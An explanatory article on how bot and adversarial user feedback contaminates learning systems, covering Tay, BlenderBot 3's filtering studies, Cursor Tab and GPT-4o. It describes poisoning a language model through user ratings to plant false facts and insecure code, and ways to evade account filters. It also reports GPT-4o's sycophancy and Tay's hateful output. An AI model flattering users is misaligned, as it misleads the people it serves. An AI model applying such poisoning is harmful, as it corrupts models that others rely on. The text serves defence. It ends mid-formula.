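# How learning systems recognise bots among their users and recover after learning from them

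## How deployed systems learn from their users, and where bots enter

Many computer programs keep changing after release because their operators train them on what users do. A video site reorders its suggestions based on what people watched yesterday. An advertising system bids more to reach visitors like those who bought something last week, and a chatbot's developer adjusts the model towards answers that users gave a thumbs-up. These are *learning systems*, programs whose parameters, scores or stored memory change in response to the interactions they record.

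Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Are We Recommending To?*, a position paper from Spotify, that designers of recommender systems have assumed for two decades that a human receives each recommendation and acts on it. That assumption is now often false. The *counterparty*, meaning whoever is on the other side of an interaction, may be a person or a *bot*, a counterparty whose actions are carried out by software. If the operator trains the system on bot behaviour as though it were human, the system can end up with a false picture of people. This is called *contamination*, a change in what the system has learned that comes from records outside the population the operator wants it to learn from.

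### The learning loop

Suppose an online shop shows a visitor ten pairs of headphones. The visitor opens the third, stays on the page for forty seconds and leaves. The shop's servers log the account, the ten products, their order, the click and the time. This record becomes a *feedback signal* once the operator treats a click, or forty seconds of reading, as evidence of quality. Training then adjusts the system to score similar products higher for similar visitors, so the next visitor sees a different ten. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes this cycle in three stages (users produce data, data produce a model, and the model's output influences users) and warns that it can reinforce itself.

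A bad record can therefore affect a system long after it was logged. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) describes systems in which each retraining uses all the data observed so far, so a false click from March is still in the training set in October. Bots can also affect the data indirectly, because recommenders usually show only their top-scoring items. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), for example, defines the recommended list as the k items with the highest scores for a user at a given time. An item just below the cut gets few clicks because few people see it. If bots lift it over the cut, more people see it and some of them click. Those clicks are genuine but would not have happened without the bots, and they stay in the log even if an operator later deletes every bot record.

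Early recommenders learned largely from ratings, which users have to give deliberately. Abdollahpouri and colleagues recount that the mobile web brought a shift to implicit signals such as clicks, scrolling, time on a page and purchases. This shift made it much easier for software to produce training data by accident, because any program that loads pages and follows links leaves implicit signals, even if nobody behind it is interested in the items.

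### Where bots enter

Bots enter the loop as counterparties, and the role a bot plays decides which signal it disturbs.

| The bot acts as | What the log holds | What training may treat it as evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor | Page views, clicks, time on page | Interest |
| Rater | Stars, thumbs up or down, a choice between two answers | Quality |
| Voter | Upvotes, likes, follows | A community's approval |
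| Buyer or sales lead | Orders, sign-ups, completed enquiry forms | Demand, or the value of the advertisement that brought the visitor |
| Conversation partner | Messages, corrections, complaints | How people talk and what they want |

Visiting takes the least effort of these roles and is the easiest to fall into by accident. The others often require an account, and bots are reaching account-only areas too. Monthly AI bot traffic to login pages rose more than eightfold in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the security company DataDome reported in *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (Pogorelec, 2026). Each action behind a login is attached to a profile, and personalised systems train on these profiles.

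### Hostile bots, harmless automation and AI agents

Hostile bots write fake reviews, defraud advertisers and flood forums with spam. In *Botcha*, a study of bot detection by Adobe researchers, Dhamnani, Sinha and colleagues (2021) observe that such bots have an incentive to disguise themselves as people, while well-behaved bots identify themselves as bots. But a bot that is hostile to a website may not be targeting the site's learning system. Someone who scrapes a shop's prices through a disguised browser wants the prices, and leaves false signs of interest in the shop's log as a by-product.

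Harmless automation includes search-engine crawlers, programs that check whether a site is up, and price-comparison tools. Analysts have long known that it gets into data. *Data Preprocessing for Evaluation of Recommendation Models in E-Commerce* (2019) warned that crawlers and shopping bots skew click statistics, and suggested treating a rate of about one click per second as a warning sign. That rule catches fast crawlers but would miss the accounts that researchers build to study recommenders, which have to behave like users for the study to work. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) used more than 150 Google accounts created for the study. They watched videos from real people's viewing histories, playing each video for half as long as the person had watched it. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization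 Algorithms at Scale* (2026), a language model ran each account, under instructions to like a tweet, follow its author or open the replies at least once in every five tweets, so that the platform's algorithm would have enough to learn from. The accounts in these studies were not meant to cause harm and were very few compared with a platform's real audience, but they were built to produce feedback signals.

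AI agents are harder to classify. An *AI agent* is a bot driven by a language model that chooses its own steps towards a goal, often on a person's behalf. In *AI bots are reshaping the internet as human traffic loses dominance*, Shrivastava separates agents from AI crawlers, which collect pages in bulk for indexing or training, and from AI fetchers, which look something up when a person asks a chatbot a question. An agent can also act on what it finds. If a person asks for the best wireless earbuds under $250, for example, the agent might open forty product pages and buy one pair. The sale reflects real demand, since somebody will wear the earbuds, but the other thirty-nine page views reflect how the agent compares products. A system that trains on those views as browsing interest learns how the software behaves rather than what the person likes.

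So an operator who deletes all non-human activity discards records of real sales, and one who keeps everything also keeps a lot of mechanical comparison. The balance probably differs by product. Abdollahpouri and colleagues argue that people will delegate most readily when they can state their preferences in advance, a machine can check the result and little is at stake. Reordering printer paper meets all three conditions, while planning a honeymoon meets none. For purchases in between, an agent may draw up a shortlist from which the person chooses, so one session contains both human and agent behaviour. The researchers have not measured this, but if they are right, agent records will accumulate in routine purchases and stay rarer in music or fiction.

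Agents also undermine an older way of telling people from bots, which is to assume that only humans buy. That assumption was sensible in 2021, when Dhamnani and colleagues trained their detector by labelling the sessions of known purchasers as human.

### How much traffic is automated

On 3 June 2026 Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for millions of websites, announced that bots had passed people online for the first time. Bots accounted for 57.5% of traffic and people for 42.5%, according to Tom's Hardware's *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments* (2026). Cloudflare counted only the requests that browsers and other programs send to servers for HTML, the code of web pages, according to the chart label quoted by Affiverse. Across all types of content, bots accounted for 34.8% in the same month, according to Cloudflare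 data reprinted in TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026). The gap is probably because a person's browser also fetches the images, fonts and scripts on each page, whereas many crawlers fetch only the page.

The claim "for the first time" is also doubtful. Cloudflare (2025) reported that non-AI bots made half of all HTML requests at the start of 2025, seven percentage points more than people did. On 2 December 2025, people made 47% of requests, so bots of all kinds made the other 53%. Compared with those figures, the June number is a modest rise. Prince conceded that the date of the crossover was unclear because the data were "a bit messy".

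Other companies' estimates of bot traffic differ widely. Thales, a French group that sells bot protection, classed 53% of the traffic it observed in 2025 as automated, with harmful bots making up 40% of all traffic and benign bots 13%, according to Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic*. Pogorelec reports that DataDome, which also sells bot protection, found about 26.5% across more than 75,000 customer sites between July 2025 and June 2026, half of Thales's share for an overlapping period. No provider sees the whole web, according to an analyst cited in Osmonbekov's *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (2026), and the companies define and detect bots differently. Thales can count only the AI clients that it detects or that declare themselves, for instance by signing their requests cryptographically. A company's classification can also change over time. TechnologyChecker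 found that Cloudflare's bot share jumped by about two points on 24 September 2026, with rises on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore, and attributed the jump to a probable change in classification.

Even an exact figure for bot traffic would be a share of requests, whereas a learning system trains on actions such as ratings and sales. Most automated requests never lead to either. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, an engineer remarks that one question to a research agent can set off around 20 searches. The person who asked may do nothing further. Prince told NBC News that "bots don't click on ads" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026). That is fair for crawlers, but click-fraud bots do click on ads, which is why Google filters invalid traffic out of its advertising data. Traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew 7,851% in a year, according to figures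 from the security company HUMAN cited by Osmonbekov, although crawlers gathering training data still made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic.

Bots' share of a site's traffic can be very different from their share of the data a system learns from, as one shop's figures show. In a single week, Dhamnani and colleagues counted more than 100 million page requests, which they grouped into 6 million visits, and 36,000 of those visits (0.6%) ended in a purchase. If a crawler made half of all the requests but bought nothing, it would not affect a system that learned only from purchases. But if bots placed the orders in 360 of the visits that ended in a purchase, they would account for 0.006% of all visits, too few to notice in traffic statistics, and 1% of the data that system learned from.

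### Why more data does not average bot records out

One per cent would hardly matter if bot records behaved like random noise. When people rate a film, each rating strays a little from the person's settled opinion, up about as often as down, so over thousands of ratings the errors largely cancel. Bot errors push in the same direction, so they do not cancel. Suppose 60% of people approve of a post, and one vote in ten comes from bots that always approve. Measured approval is then 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 100% = 64%. Collecting more votes makes this wrong answer look more precise, because the usual margin of error shrinks from about three points either way with 1,000 votes to a tenth of a point with a million, while the estimate stays centred on 64%.

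Bots need not act identically for this to happen. It is enough that they resemble one another. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out the algebra for language models voting on an answer, and it holds equally for upvotes. Take N votes, each positive with probability p, and let ρ be the average correlation between any two of them. The variance of the average vote, which measures how far it is likely to stray by chance, is

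p(1 − p)/N × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

As N grows, the variance approaches zero if the votes are independent (ρ = 0), but levels off at p(1 − p)ρ if ρ is positive. N correlated votes carry as much information as N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of only 0.05, a crowd of any size provides no more information than 20 independent voters.

For programs that run on the same language model, ρ can be far higher. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that when small models estimated quantities, the errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, so 30 answers were worth only 1.10 independent ones. Across four data sets, answers from different models still correlated at between 0.37 and 0.60, and at those values even an unlimited number of models is worth fewer than three independent ones. *Epistemic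 Sybil Resistance* (2026) shows formally that varying the prompts cannot remove an error that all the agents share.

Agents that shop for different people with different wishes may well correlate less than agents that estimate quantities. The nearest evidence on behaviour comes from Moltbook, a social network exclusively for AI agents. In *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, Li, Han and Zhang (2026) compared nine ways of predicting which new forum an agent would post in next. Suggesting the most popular forums worked as well as the best method, within statistical error, and the methods that built a profile of each agent did worse, even for very active agents. They offer shared underlying models as one possible explanation, but could not test it because the data do not record which model runs which agent. If such agents mixed with people on an ordinary platform,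 Li and colleagues expect their records to push recommendations further towards what is already popular and make individual tastes harder to detect. The records would also distort testing, so an operator who compared two recommenders on unfiltered logs might discard the one that served people better.

A crawler that opens every product page the same number of times does less damage than a group of bots that repeatedly favours particular items. The crawler narrows the gaps between products' click shares but doesn't change their order.

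### What to ask of each case

Each case below raises three questions: how the bots' data got in, how the operator could have recognised it, and how the operator could undo its effect. These need separate answers. For example, an operator may know exactly which accounts were bots but have no easy way to remove what the system learned from them, or may have a clean earlier copy of the model but not know which records to leave out when training resumes.

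Few operators publish what bots have done to their systems, so the first evidence often concerns hostile people. Much of it also applies to bots, because a person who deliberately feeds a chatbot abuse and a script that does the same use the same channel and leave the same kind of record, which the operator can remove in the same way. But bots can act on a larger scale. People get tired and differ from one another, whereas one script can run thousands of similar accounts through the night. That similarity makes the accounts more damaging to a system that counts each as a separate user, though it also gives the operator a pattern to look for.

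## BlenderBot 3: deciding which users a chatbot should learn from

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that wrote like an American teenager. The company wanted people aged 18 to 24 to chat with it for fun and expected it to improve through these conversations. "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets", one of its developers told BuzzFeed, according to Walker (2016) in Reason. Microsoft took Tay offline after 16 hours, when it had sent more than 96,000 tweets, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016), or about 100 a minute. Some of the tweets denied the Holocaust, praised Hitler or abused women.

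Tay is probably the best-known case of users corrupting a learning system, but the public record does not show how much of its offensive output was learned, or how far its parameters or memory had changed. Users discovered that Tay would tweet whatever they wrote after "repeat after me", and many of the offensive tweets arose that way. Repeating a sentence on command requires no learning and need not affect what the program writes to anyone else. Other replies had no such prompt. For example, when a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. Microsoft apologised two days after the launch in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). It blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, and admitted a "critical oversight", but did not say what the vulnerability was.

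Microsoft had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested Tay before the launch, and it had experience with XiaoIce, a similar chatbot used by some 40 million people in China. None of this prepared it for Twitter's users. A week later the company accidentally put Tay back online during testing, and the bot got stuck in a loop, talking to itself and several other accounts, as Meyer (2016) describes in *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously*. It tweeted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to more than 200,000 followers. If Tay was still learning at that point, its own account was one of the most active it was learning from.

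### BlenderBot 3

Meta released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022. Visitors could give each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and choose a reason for a thumbs-down, such as "off-topic" or "nonsensical". They had to agree not to provoke offensive statements on purpose. Meyer (2022) reported in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’* that the bot was offensive almost as soon as it went online. According to Meta AI's launch post, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the company had collected 70,000 conversations three days after the launch, and users had flagged 0.11% of the replies as inappropriate.

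Unlike Tay, BlenderBot 3 had probably not learned its offensive replies from that week's visitors. Meta AI described a cycle of collecting feedback, using it to improve the model and then putting the new version online. Three days after the launch, it still described the 70,000 conversations as material for future improvements. The delay gave Meta's researchers time to decide whose feedback to use.

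That decision mattered because many visitors were hostile. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier, a program that labels text as safe or unsafe, had flagged more than 5% of its messages. By this arbitrary threshold, 60,128 conversations, about a quarter, were adversarial. A small trial before the release, with visitors recruited through advertising, had drawn far fewer. After press coverage, many visitors wanted to talk about divisive politics or about Meta and its chief executive. The trial had therefore given the researchers a poor idea of the data they would later collect, much like Microsoft's user studies.

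### The SafetyMix benchmark

In a companion study, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Meta researchers Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested *user-level filtering*, which accepts or rejects a record based on everything the same account has contributed. They reasoned that people who behave badly tend to do so repeatedly, so an account's other records help in judging a doubtful one.

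To test this, the researchers needed data in which they knew which users were lying, so they built a benchmark called SafetyMix. They started with 30,000 messages that crowdworkers had written and labelled as safe or unsafe. About 10% were unsafe. Half of the messages were ordinary, and half came from crowdworkers who had tried to make them hard to classify, for instance by writing something cruel without using rude words. The researchers assigned about ten messages to each simulated user and changed some of the labels according to the type of user. In each experiment, they trained a safety classifier on only 200 messages and used 24 more for tuning. Half the users were honest "helpers" and half were "trolls".

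The researchers then tested the classifier on 1,000 messages with correct labels, 900 safe and 100 unsafe. They scored it by balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on safe and on unsafe messages, so a classifier that labelled every message safe would have an error rate of 50% rather than 10%.

The simulated trolls behaved in six ways:

- A standard troll gives the wrong label 80% of the time.
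- A master troll does the same with messages that are hard to classify.
- A lazy troll assigns labels at random 80% of the time, so many of them are right by luck.
- A safe troll marks everything safe.
- An unsafe troll marks everything unsafe.
- A gaslight troll submits only unsafe messages that are hard to classify, and marks them all safe.

### Four ways of filtering

All four filters need an assessment of each label that does not come from the user who supplied it. Ju and colleagues obtained one by cross-validation. They divided the training data into several parts, trained a model on all but one, and used it to predict the labels in the remaining part. They repeated this for each part, so every record received a prediction from a model that had not been trained on it.

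*Per-example removal* deletes each record whose label disagrees with the prediction. *Per-user removal* deletes every record from accounts whose share of disagreements exceeds a threshold. The combined method first deletes every record from the worst accounts, then deletes individual disagreements from the rest. Its threshold for accounts can be more lenient, because the second step removes some of the bad records that the first misses.

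The last method gives each record a score instead of passing judgement on whole accounts:

score(x) = α f(x) + (1 − α) g(the user's other records)

Here f(x) is the trustworthiness of the record itself, measured as the probability the model assigns to the user's label. If the user marked a message safe and the model gives it a 45% probability of being unsafe, f(x) is 0.55. The second term, g, is the average of f over the user's other records, and α sets how much weight the record gets relative to those others. The filter removes records that score below a threshold. Ju and colleagues tuned both α and the threshold, but the values in the following example are made up.

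Suppose a user marks the message "You're very articulate for someone from there" as safe. It might be a clumsy compliment or a slight, and the model puts f at 0.55. Per-example removal would keep the record whoever sent it, because the model leans slightly towards "safe" too. Now look at the accounts. If the model generally gives the correct label a probability of 0.85, the other records of an honest user average 0.85. Those of a troll who flips four labels in five average 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.29. With α at 0.5 and a threshold of 0.6, the results are:

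- honest account: 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.70, so the filter keeps the record;
- troll's account: 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.29 = 0.42, so the filter removes it.

The score depends on the individual record as well as the user's history. If the honest user marks an obvious insult as safe, with f at 0.10, the score falls to 0.475 and the record is removed. If the troll contributes a question about library opening hours that is correctly marked safe, with f at 0.95, the record scores 0.62 and is kept.

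### Error rates

The table gives the classifier's error rate for each kind of troll. For the last column, the researchers used their knowledge of who had done what to remove the trolls' bad records, which shows how well a perfect filter would do.

| Users mixed with helpers | No filter | Per-example removal | Per-user removal | Combined | Soft score | Bad records known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
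| None (helpers only) | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Standard trolls | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Master trolls | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Lazy trolls | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Safe trolls | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Unsafe trolls | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Gaslight trolls | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

Against standard trolls, the combined method cut the error rate from 31% to 12%, close to the best possible rate of 8%. Deleting whole accounts without the second step led to more errors (23%) than ignoring which account each message came from (19%). Ju and colleagues explain that a troll who lies 80% of the time still supplies some correct labels, and the classifier needed those because it had only 200 messages to learn from.

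The combined method found 83% of the standard trolls' bad records, but nearly half of the records it removed were sound. Losing that sound data was worthwhile when half the users were trolls. When all the users were helpers, filtering raised the classifier's error rate from 4% to 5%, or to 6% with per-user removal. The soft score did not raise it. Differences of one point mean little, though, in averages of five or ten runs on such small data sets.

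### Why filtering failed against gaslight trolls

Against gaslight trolls, every filter in the table did worse than no filter. Ju and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the data held no correctly labelled examples of such difficult unsafe messages. The lack of such examples is a serious weakness because the filters check labels with a model that learns from the same crowd.

If gaslight trolls submit dozens of polite sentences implying that some group of people doesn't belong in the country, all marked safe, the model learns to predict "safe" for similar sentences. Per-example removal deletes records whose labels disagree with the model's prediction, so it keeps the trolls' false labels and deletes a helper's correct "unsafe" label on a similar sentence. The measurements fit this account. Per-example removal caught only 12% of the bad records, and 71% of the records it removed were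 good. Unsafe messages were also rare among the helpers' contributions. If the training sample kept the proportions of the original pool, the helpers supplied about ten correctly marked unsafe messages against about a hundred falsely marked ones, so losing even a few correct labels would hurt training.

This cannot be the whole explanation. In this setting, per-user removal had the highest error rate, 38%, even though it deleted only gaslight trolls' records and found 63% of them. The paper gives no reason. Tuning may have contributed, because the researchers chose thresholds and decided when to stop training using a small validation set whose labels came from the same mixture of users. If trolls had mislabelled most of the unsafe messages in that set too, classifiers that missed such messages would have scored better on it.

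An operator can avoid the circularity by checking labels with a model that learned from a trusted source. Ju and colleagues did this in their test on real conversations, though for a different reason.

### The test on real conversations

The researchers also tested the filters on 527 messages that people had written to BlenderBot 3 in 81 conversations. Three crowdworkers judged whether each message was a good response, and the filters had to find those that the majority judged bad. The writers had not labelled their own messages, so the researchers treated every message as if its writer had marked it safe, which made the bad ones resemble a gaslight troll's. This time the score came from an existing safety classifier, trained on clean crowdworker labels and other public data, rather than a model trained on the visitors' data.

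With that classifier, the soft score found more of the bad messages at a given level of precision than judging each message alone did, for various values of α. The study shows this as a curve and gives no single figure for the improvement. The test was narrower than the benchmark because it measured how well the filters spotted bad messages, not whether a chatbot trained on the remaining messages improved. A safety classifier is also an imperfect way to find bad messages. In the wider set of conversations, crowdworkers rated 31% of people's messages as poor, but fewer than half of those were rude or inappropriate, and the others were mostly off-topic or made no sense.

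### What became of BlenderBot 3

In June 2023 Xu, Ju and colleagues presented BlenderBot 3x, a successor trained on the conversations from the public site. In their tests, user-level filtering of real thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes helped very little. They trained a *reward model*, a classifier that predicts whether people would call a chatbot's reply good, on 94,428 votes from visitors. It was right 80.7% of the time. After they removed users who disagreed too often with cross-validated predictions, accuracy rose to 82.0%. A reward model trained on 22,928 crowdworker labels reached 88.8%, and adding the filtered votes to those labels raised this only to 89.2%. Crowdworkers also labelled the test data, which favours models trained on crowdworker labels, but the gap between the vote-trained and label-trained models is large.

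The filter had less to correct on the real site than in SafetyMix, where half the users were trolls and the standard trolls flipped 80% of their labels. People who abused the bot seem to have used the buttons fairly honestly. Crowdworkers agreed with 80.9% of the thumbs-ups in adversarial conversations, compared with 91.7% in ordinary ones. The thumbs-ups in adversarial conversations carried little information, since crowdworkers also approved of 76.6% of the unrated replies there, but they were not systematically false. Sincere disagreement, which a filter designed to catch liars can do little about, may have been the larger problem. Crowdworkers approved of 53% of the replies that visitors had marked as nonsensical.

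Visitors' messages did more harm as training data than their votes did. When Xu and colleagues added all the messages to the training data of a smaller, 3-billion-parameter version as text to imitate, the share of its replies that the reward model rated as good fell from 82.9% to 79.0%. This is the closest measured result to what people suppose happened to Tay. Training on the bot's own past replies, sorted into good and bad by the reward model, raised the share rated as good to 90.4%.

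For the full-size model, the researchers sorted past replies in the same way and discarded the positive examples from any user who had written unsafe messages. After three rounds of training, crowdworkers rated 94.4% of the model's replies as good, up from 85.3% for the original. The researchers did not train a version without the user-level rule, so it is unknown how much the rule contributed. Their smaller experiments suggest that the reward model, which was trained on paid labels, produced most of the improvement.

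Meta released the conversations for other researchers to use. Its code repository for this work, ParlAI, has been read-only since 3 November 2023, and BlenderBot 3x is the most recent BlenderBot on the repository's project list.

### Applying the method to bots

As far as anyone knows, all the real users in these studies were people, and the simulated trolls imitated people. Ju and colleagues did not test bots or users who spread their activity over several accounts. The formulas apply unchanged to a bot that submits false labels, but whether they work depends mostly on how many records each account contributes.

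Suppose an honest user's labels disagree with the model 15% of the time and a bot's 70% of the time, and the operator rejects any account where at least half the labels disagree. If each account has ten records and the disagreements are independent, the rule rejects 95% of the bots and 1% of the honest users. If each account has only one record, there is no history to average, so user-level filtering becomes per-example removal and rejects 70% of the bots and 15% of the honest users.

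A bot's owner can cause this deliberately by spreading votes across many accounts. A thousand false votes from 100 accounts give the filter ten votes per account, while the same votes from 1,000 accounts give it one each. A script can easily register that many accounts if registration needs only an email address. The protection therefore depends on how much money, time or identity checking a new account requires. Proof of personhood, which ties an account to one human being, is an attempt to make new accounts harder to get. An operator could also refuse to learn from an account until it has built up some history. This would slow down attackers, but the system would also learn nothing from genuine newcomers.

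Bots that reuse accounts should be easier to catch than human trolls. Trolls sometimes answer honestly, so Ju and colleagues lost useful data when they deleted whole accounts. A simple script that always votes the same way leaves a long, consistent history, and the chatbot's operator can delete all of it without losing anything useful.

A more careful bot can instead build a good history and exploit it. In the worked example, the honest account's other records averaged 0.85. A bot could match that average by labelling easy messages correctly, then submit a false label on a borderline message, which would score 0.70 and pass. Building the reputation takes little effort, since a language model can label thousands of easy messages correctly. The tactic still limits the attacker to a small share of false records, so it matters most where a few bad ratings can do damage. Experiments on poisoning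 through ratings have examined that possibility.

An operator could respond by scoring groups of accounts. The formula would replace "the user's other records" with the records of all accounts that, for example, signed up within the same hour or vote on the same items in the same order. The average would then cover many records even if each account had only one. This uses the similarity between bots, but it would also penalise honest people who behave alike, such as a class of students who all register during a lesson.

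Harmless bots are harder to identify by checking for wrong answers, because their records can be accurate. In SafetyMix, every message has a correct label, and a user who often departs from it counts as unreliable, but clicks and purchases have no correct answer to check against. A filter trained on popular taste might accept the records of a shopping agent that opens forty product pages and reject those of a person who likes obscure music. An AI agent that labels every SafetyMix message correctly would also pass as a reliable user. Its labels do no harm if the operator only wants accurate safety labels, but they contaminate the data if the operator wants to know what people find offensive.

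## Language models updated from user ratings: GPT-4o, Cursor and a poisoning experiment

Meta's researchers gained little from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes of BlenderBot 3's visitors, but other companies have trained models on feedback from far more users. OpenAI has trained ChatGPT partly on users' ratings. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models, trains some of those models on how programmers respond to the code the models suggest. In both cases, a user's action passes through several stages before it changes a model's parameters, and those stages determine how much damage a false signal can do.

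### From a rating to a change in parameters

Cursor's simplest model, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Shomil Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company trains on those key presses. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If programmers accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

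0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so showing it pays only if p is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's length and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The reward then has to change the model. Tab is a *policy*, a function that assigns a probability to each possible action, and Cursor trains it with a *policy gradient*. For each recorded action, the training program works out which change in the parameters would make that action more likely, then multiplies this change by the reward:

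change in θ = η × R × ∇ log π(a | s, θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, s for the state of the code, a for the action, R for the reward and η for a small step size. A positive reward makes the action more likely next time, a negative one makes it less likely, and a reward of zero leaves the parameters unchanged. In a toy model with one parameter that shows a certain suggestion half the time, with a step size of 0.1, one acceptance raises that probability from 50% to 50.9%, and one rejection lowers it to 49.7%. Each change is small, but Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day in September 2025, and the same parameters serve every user.

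A bot can push such a system over the threshold for showing a suggestion. If people accept some type of suggestion 20% of the time, showing it earns −0.05 on average, so Tab learns to stay silent. If a script that accepts everything produces one record in ten, the measured acceptance rate rises to 0.9 × 20% + 10% = 28%. The average reward rises to +0.03, and Tab learns to show everyone a suggestion that people reject 80% of the time. Just over 6% of records coming from the script would be enough to cause this.

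OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as a process in which the model writes new responses to a prompt and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. No user has seen these new responses, so developers commonly rate them with a reward model trained on user ratings, like the one for BlenderBot 3x. Other methods skip the reward model and train directly on the answers that users rated. They make upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely, using a frozen copy of the model as a reference to limit how far the trained model drifts.

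With either approach, a thumbs-up applies to the whole answer. The user may have liked the tone, but training also reinforces the facts in the answer and the style of any code.

### Teaching a model false facts through ratings

An experiment led by researchers at MIT, first posted in 2025 and since revised, tested whether a single user could exploit this to change what a model tells everyone else. The user could only write prompts and rate answers. Users can only reward answers that the model gives, and the model is unlikely to produce the attacker's false claim by itself. The researchers therefore had the model choose at random between the false claim and an ordinary answer, then gave ratings that favoured the false claim. After training, they asked plain questions about the same subject to see whether the model repeated the claim.

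They trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using KTO, one of the direct methods. The standard training set had 2,000 examples, 200 (10%) of them poisoned. Some tests presented two answers, one of them false. In others, the model answered an open question and GPT-4o judged the response.

The researchers first measured an upper bound. They let the attacker write the model's answers straight into the training data, which no ordinary user can do. With this privileged access, the trained model chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open ones. The results for an ordinary user, who could only prompt and rate, were lower:

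| What the user tried to teach | False or insecure answer chosen, multiple choice | Effect on open questions |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal exists | Rose from 5% to 51%, or to 65% with a variant of the attack | None in sets of up to 5,000 examples |
| False financial news | Rose from 34% to 80.7% | None in sets of up to 5,000 examples |
| Insecure code | Rose to 53% | Insecure code in 60% of answers |

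The variant that reached 65% added the later test question to the prompts that the attacker rated.

On the multiple-choice questions, a model that guessed between the two answers would pick the false one half the time. The rise from 5% to 51% therefore means the model went from rejecting the false claim to guessing. The 53% for insecure code is also close to chance. The figures of 65% and 80.7% are stronger evidence that the model had come to prefer the false claim.

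The attack mostly failed on open questions, which are closer to what users ask. After training on 1,000 to 5,000 examples, up to 40% of them poisoned, the model still gave its original answers about the invented animal and the financial news. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the false claim appeared in 16% of answers. The attack worked better with insecure code. After only 200 poisoned examples, 60% of the model's programs switched off the check that a website's security certificate is valid. The researchers suggest that training can strengthen a tendency a model already has more easily than it can teach a new fact that contradicts earlier training. Programmers sometimes switch off the certificate check, so the model had probably seen such code before.

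The attack left the model's general ability intact. Scores on TinyMMLU, a shortened version of a widely used exam in many subjects, stayed at around 60% after the training about the invented animal and changed little in the other two cases. An operator who tested each new version only with a general exam would not have noticed anything wrong.

Adding ordinary feedback did not weaken the attack much either. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% before training. Poisoning 1% of the records had most of the effect of poisoning 10%, whereas bots that cast 1% of the votes on a post can move its approval by at most one percentage point. The researchers hypothesise that the poisoned examples all push the parameters in the same direction, while ordinary feedback pushes in unrelated directions and so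 does not cancel their effect. Ratings of recipes and cover letters, for example, contain no information about the stock market. If so, bots could do harm with a small share of all ratings, as long as they supplied most of the ratings on some narrow subject.

The result may depend on the training method. When the researchers repeated the animal test with Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, they reported effects of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open questions. They call this comparable to KTO, but both figures are far below 51% or 65%.

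The experiment used small models, and its ordinary feedback came from a public data set rather than a product's users. The researchers generated the poisoned records with a script and did not pass them through the filters that a company might apply. User-level filtering might catch one account that submits 200 ratings about the same imaginary animal, but probably not a bot that uses a new account for each rating. Sun, Du and colleagues (2024), in *FDI*, had already named bot accounts as a way to attack code assistants that learn from accepted and edited suggestions. Neither study is evidence that anyone has attacked a commercial product this way.

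### GPT-4o: a faulty update and its rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of memory (what ChatGPT stores about a user between conversations) and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

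A small calculation with invented numbers shows how a new signal can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the candid answer leads by

0.2(1 − w) − 0.4w = 0.2 − 0.6w

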